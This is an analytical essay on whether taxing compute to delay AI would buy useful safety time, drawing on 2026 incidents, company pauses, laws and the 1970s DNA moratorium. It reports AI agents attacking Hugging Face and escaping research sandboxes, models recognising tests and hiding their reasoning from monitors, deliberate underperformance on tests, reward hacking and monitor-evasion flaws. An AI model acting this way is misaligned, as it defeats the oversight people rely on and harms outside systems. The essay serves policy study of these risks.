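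The figure covers only the company that compiled it, and it measures effort rather than results. Adding people also doesn't increase knowledge proportionally, since they may duplicate one another's work or wait for the same chips. If extra staff had the same diminishing returns that Gan assumes for extra compute, and half of all learning still needed no dedicated resources, 77 percent more effort would speed up learning by only about 17 percent.

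OpenAI's safety effort grew significantly faster after the company responded to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. This suggests that misbehavior by a strong model did more to expand the effort than the passage of time. If a tax had delayed those agents by a year, it would have delayed the attack and the extra hiring too.

That supports the view that safety follows capability, but only for this part of the effort. The safety team was already growing before July, and the people hired because of the attack have kept working since. A delay starting now would give extra months to a much larger team than a delay starting in January would have. The attack may therefore be a reason to expect a delay to help more today than it would have a year earlier.

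Compute is the other main input. Gan's 5 percent share for safety research is an assumption, and his paper on the allocation of compute cites much larger figures. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

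In Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 20 percent makes learning 1.5 times as fast. If developers did this during a 12-month delay at the start of the takeoff period, the risk would fall from 75 to about 27 percent, rather than to 40 percent. A pledge has this effect only if it is a share of current compute. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a fifth of its 2023 total is 5 percent of its compute a year later and 0.3 percent after three years.

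Outsiders would find it hard to check what share a company spends on safety. Gan cites research showing that compute is detectable, and that cloud providers can tell training from serving customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because safety work can also make models more capable. For example, better methods for getting a model to follow instructions reduce one kind of danger but also make the model more useful for other tasks, including AI research.

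This overlap also makes results harder to measure. Suppose a company tests whether its models refuse to help with a crime, and the refusal rate rises from 80 to 95 percent between one model and the next. Researchers may have found a better way to train refusals, or the new model may be more capable and so better at recognizing criminal requests. In the second case, a delay in building the model would have postponed the improvement too. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test last year's and this year's safety methods on the same model. If the newer methods did better, the gain would have come from safety research, and researchers could in principle have made it without waiting for a stronger model.

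In a similar test, researchers could develop a safety method on an older model and apply it unchanged to a newer one. If it worked nearly as well there, that would support the assumption in Gan's main scenario that early knowledge keeps its value.

### When models recognise their tests

In some respects, checking whether a model is safe has become harder. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce risks from AI, describes the safety testing of OpenAI's model Astra, released in September 2026. The testers found that around half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its *chain of thought*, the written log of its reasoning, Astra wrote much less there. Both of the main ways to check a model, watching how it behaves in tests and reading its reasoning, had begun to fail.

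Rodriguez also says that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Her account is secondhand, and she is arguing for a slowdown. A model that recognises a test may behave the same way when nobody is testing it, but testers can't assume so, because researchers have caught other models deliberately doing badly on tests when a good score would have kept them from being deployed.

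The loss could offset a lot of research. Suppose a set of tests catches 80 percent of a model's dangerous faults, which developers then fix, and the model later learns to recognise half the tests and behaves well in those. The tests now catch 40 percent of the faults, so the share they miss rises from 20 to 60 percent. The danger triples if it is proportional to the faults missed. At the rate of learning in Gan's scenario, researchers would need almost 13 months to make up for it. The 80 percent is invented, and real developers have other safeguards.

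In Gan's model, safety knowledge only accumulates, except in an extension where some of it stops protecting later models. The loss of useful tests is an example of that extension. Delay has a different effect here than it does with ordinary learning that follows capability, because new models remove knowledge instead of adding it. A tax that delays such a model keeps existing tests useful for longer, but testing will be no more effective against that model when it arrives unless researchers use the added time to develop tests it can't recognise.

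Researchers could start on that work now, because today's models already recognise when they are being tested. This supports Amodei's claim that current models are good enough to learn from. Nobody can find out whether tests that fool Astra would also fool a much stronger model until that model exists.

Cheating also appears to have changed from model to model. GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate could mean that newer models are more inclined to exploit loopholes, but METR thinks its test prompts can also influence the rate. Better detection could also explain part of any increase in detected cheating.

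Outside researchers face a further delay in learning from new models. The Indian Express reports that much of the acceleration METR described at Anthropic came from unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Only Anthropic's staff and outsiders it approves can study such models. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. University researchers and government institutes, which supporters of delay rely on for progress outside the race, will generally be working on older models.

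If a tax didn't change how long developers kept new models unreleased, outside researchers would still be the same number of months behind, but models would change less in that time. What the researchers learned from an older model would then apply more closely to the newest one. This benefit doesn't depend on faster research, and Gan's model, in which a single developer studies its own models, doesn't include it.

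### What experts believe a year would achieve

Expert judgments might fill some of the gap left by the measurements, but most recent ones are about how soon danger will arrive. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, as expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones adds that most people who worry about such risks expect them in a few years, not a few months.

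Someone who agrees with Christiano has a strong reason to want a delay soon, but still needs to know what researchers would do with the extra time. If they would learn almost nothing during a one-year delay, a disaster that would have come in six months would come in eighteen.

Experts have recently been wrong even about timing, where some data exist. According to thezvi, METR's team didn't expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Judgments about how productive safety research is have had no comparable test.

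The existing figures for the effect of a delay are either rough judgments or assumptions. The table roughly converts them to a common measure, the share of later danger that a year's delay removes.

| Who | How the number came about | Later danger removed by a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, converted by Gan | The group's example risks of 75 and 40 percent, which Gan attributed to a 12-month pause | 64 percent |
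| Bostrom, for a year before AGI | Assumed, to illustrate a pattern | 5 or 10 percent |
| Bostrom, for the year just after AGI arrives | Assumed, to illustrate a pattern | 43 percent |

The highest figure is more than ten times the lowest. Neither Amodei nor Lifland gives a figure that could go in the table.

A better survey could ask people directly about the effect of time. It could describe a fixed level of capability, such as an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and ask for the chance of catastrophe if that AI arrived in 2029 and if it arrived in 2030. Suppose someone answered 30 and 24 percent. If we ignore the danger of waiting, those answers imply that an extra year removes 23 percent of the hazard. That is a yield of about 0.022 a month, a quarter of Gan's figure.

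The survey could then ask the same person to assume that no model stronger than today's would exist until shortly before that AI arrived. If the second answer rose from 24 to 29 percent, it would mean the person thinks most of the benefit of the extra year comes from studying stronger models along the way. If it stayed near 24, it would mean they think researchers can learn nearly as much from existing models.

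## What companies and governments have done with extra time

The case for delay depends on companies and governments, as well as researchers, using the time to prepare. There is already some evidence of how companies and governments use extra time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work for days or weeks after their models broke into other organisations' computers. Lawmakers passed some AI rules and postponed others.

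### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research machines for any work where they could execute code or use the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then checked the remaining work piece by piece. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

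OpenAI (2026) reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that in the meantime its staff put stricter barriers around programs that run model-written code, cut riskier work off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. They also began to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to stronger automated investigators. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

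This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it covers, so a tax on all compute would make the monitoring more expensive. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which suggests the pause had interrupted some of that work too.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 under the new requirements, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in tests based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, never did. The pause explains little of that difference, because OpenAI attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running lines of alignment research. Astra also recognises many tests as tests, which makes its perfect score weaker evidence.

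About three weeks after the restart, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had designed its August controls so that no single compromise would give a model that access. Either one mistake was enough to defeat the controls, or OpenAI hadn't yet applied them everywhere.

The second pause was broader, covering both reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it ended on October 1. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much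 of the web relies on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and now bars the training environments from the internet.

Eleven days of this work uncovered weaknesses that the August hardening had missed, so a short, concentrated effort can still find a lot, though it doesn't show how many weaknesses are left. OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

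The pause also led OpenAI to propose, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (published September 28), that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, and resumed training three days after publishing the paper.

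### Anthropic's pause, and why pauses stay short

For several weeks, Anthropic paused training unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks that models train on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that staff built during the pause to detect models probing or escaping an environment. They adapted it so that training wouldn't reward a model for evading it. By August 31, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review and others an improved classifier.

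The company also paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking skills. Before resuming, it asked every testing organisation to commit to checking that the test environment is sealed before each evaluation, having the model try to escape from it under supervision, and confirming that the task is solvable, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. It also asked them to commit to watching the run in real time and stopping it if the model exceeds its instructions.

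Neither company stopped completely. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, each paused the parts of its work that it couldn't trust until it had taken precautions. OpenAI halted training twice, for a total of 25 days. By the earlier estimates, a 25 percent tax on compute would delay the end of the takeoff period by 12 to 43 days, so OpenAI's halts lasted about as long as the delay from a modest tax.

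These pauses were probably more productive than a tax of that size would be. Each company had a specific problem to fix, could move its best engineers to it, and had set its own conditions for resuming. Under a tax, developers would continue their usual work slightly more slowly.

One advantage of a tax over a voluntary pause is that it doesn't let rivals pull ahead. Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses will fall further behind as AI takes over more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but it might fall several months behind if a rival's AI could do all of the research by itself.

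Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. A uniform tax imposes a fixed delay, so it gives companies with easy safety problems more time than they need and companies with hard ones too little.

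Rodriguez compares the alternative, safety checkpoints, to a rule that skyscraper builders must prove the existing floors are safe before adding more. Checkpoints would delay developers only until they solved the safety problem. But they would work only if tests could show that a model is safe, and Rodriguez thinks today's tests can't. The dangerous model would also exist before the checkpoint applied, so somebody could steal it.

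### Safeguards that weakened with time

Companies can also weaken their safeguards over time. Anthropic used to commit to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its new policy includes a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments", according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic does promise to publish a risk report every three to six months.

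OpenAI changed its rules in a similar direction in 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By August 2026, its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment and a former leader of its safety teams had also recently left, and its head of ethics had left after less than a year.

So we can't assume that institutions improve every month the way safety knowledge does in Gan's model. Competition caused at least part of the weakening, and a uniform tax would leave that competition in place. A year's delay could give both companies another year to loosen their rules.

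### Evaluators and the White House Accord

Outside evaluators might make company rules harder to loosen. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The pilot review by METR and Redwood uncovered a way to escape monitoring, which suggests that such access is worth having.

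But access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything. They couldn't confirm that OpenAI had made its repairs, and according to Rodriguez, testers' doubts about Astra didn't prevent its release. More time would help evaluators hire staff and develop better tests, but it wouldn't require a company to act on the results.

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the findings. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns.

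The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although its text leaves open the option of turning the four layers into law. It places no limit on speed, so in Gan's race model it doesn't slow anyone down, because each developer gains as much as before from going faster. If the audits led every developer to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the risk would fall only to the 54 percent given earlier. Gan's model doesn't cover how well the audits would work, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results.

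The accord creates auditors but gives them no extra time to work. A tax would add months, though it wouldn't oblige anyone to use them well. If a government adopted both, companies would still want to go faster, but the auditors could report what those companies did with the delay.

### How long laws take

The accord came about 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Binding rules take much longer, as the dates for the European Union's AI Act and two American state laws show.

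| Law | First proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Time from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, originally August 2026 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028, originally August 2027 | 7 years 3 months |
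| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |

The one-year figure for California excludes the time spent on SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Counting from the introduction of that bill, California took almost two years.

By the earlier estimates, a tax that doubled the price of compute would delay AI developers by one to five months, which isn't enough time to pass any of these laws and bring it into force. Even a one-year delay, which would require a tax of several hundred percent, would be long enough for only the fastest of them.

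The comparison is too harsh if lawmakers have already passed a law that has yet to take effect. A short delay can then matter a great deal, but only for models that would otherwise be finished shortly before the law takes effect. Suppose a company would finish a dangerous model two months before that date. A three-month delay would put the model under the law from its first day. If the company would have finished six months before, the same delay would only halve the time the model is outside the law.

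The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, which have little to do with losing control of AI. Its rules for general-purpose models are more relevant and were not postponed. California and New York require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop its models.

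The EU's postponement suggests that extra time alone may not be enough to prepare. Lawmakers gave companies two years to get ready for the first high-risk duties. As the deadline approached, the technical standards they needed were not ready, so the EU added 16 months. That extension is longer than the delay from any tax considered so far, and a government that saw AI slow down might feel even less pressure to keep to its timetable.

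Presidents can act faster than legislatures because an executive order needs no vote in Congress. Trump issued one on frontier AI in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it. A later president can withdraw the order, also without a vote.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Biologists once halted part of their own field before anything had gone wrong. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, and some worried that this might create new diseases. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into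 them. Scientists largely observed the request.

The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The riskiest experiments would need sealed laboratories, and a few would have to wait. They also agreed to use *biological containment*, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his colleagues had such a strain ready in 1976.

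In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, issued guidelines. They came 23 months after the letter and 16 months after the moratorium had ended. Even in this favourable case, the pause was too short for the government to write its rules, and the scientists' own agreement governed the work in the meantime. The agency relaxed the guidelines from the late 1970s as evidence grew that the experiments were safer than people had feared.

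This halt was easier than slowing AI would be. Relatively few laboratories could do the experiments, and many depended on public grants that a government could withdraw. Little money was at stake, since Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. Scientists could continue most of their other work during the halt. AI developers, by contrast, compete for a market worth far more than any of them has yet earned, and they can pay for their own research.

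Containment is also a different problem for AI, because a model can search for flaws in its container and a weakened bacterium can't. OpenAI's agents found several ways out in 11 days when told to look for them. Seven months was long enough to agree on precautions against a passive danger, but that is a poor guide to how long it would take to contain such a model.

### Learning before an incident and after one

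The biologists acted on a danger that nobody had yet seen, and Anthropic did something similar in April 2026, three months before it learned that its models had broken into real systems. Its staff were creating training environments faster than they could check them, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. The company froze all changes to those environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that checks them. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for faults such as rewarding a model for cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs.

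As part of a wider security effort in the same period, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before it returned to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

One experiment gives some idea of what the work on environments achieved. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the month, because without the freeze faulty environments would have been only a fraction of the training. It is still better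 evidence than exists for most claims about delay.

The April work did not cover evaluations, however, especially those run by other organisations. Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation records afterwards and relied largely on a single layer of protection. Real-time blocking, stricter isolation and rules for outside testers came after the summer's incidents. Anthropic found its own break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure in July led it to look.

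Institutions can therefore improve without a disaster if people already know about a problem and someone has the authority to stop other work. Anthropic's staff acted in April because they had seen smaller failures and knew that their new model was a target for attackers, not just because time had passed. People discovered the problems that nobody was checking for mainly through incidents.

A uniform tax adds more time for fixing known problems than for fixing problems that only a new model reveals. Suppose a company releases a stronger model every four months, and a tax delays all future releases by three months. The company gets three more months to work on known problems before each release. But only the gap before the first delayed release grows, from four months to seven, and later releases are still four months apart. If it takes six months to understand and fix a problem that an incident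 reveals, the company can fix problems revealed by its current model before the next release, but not problems revealed by later models.
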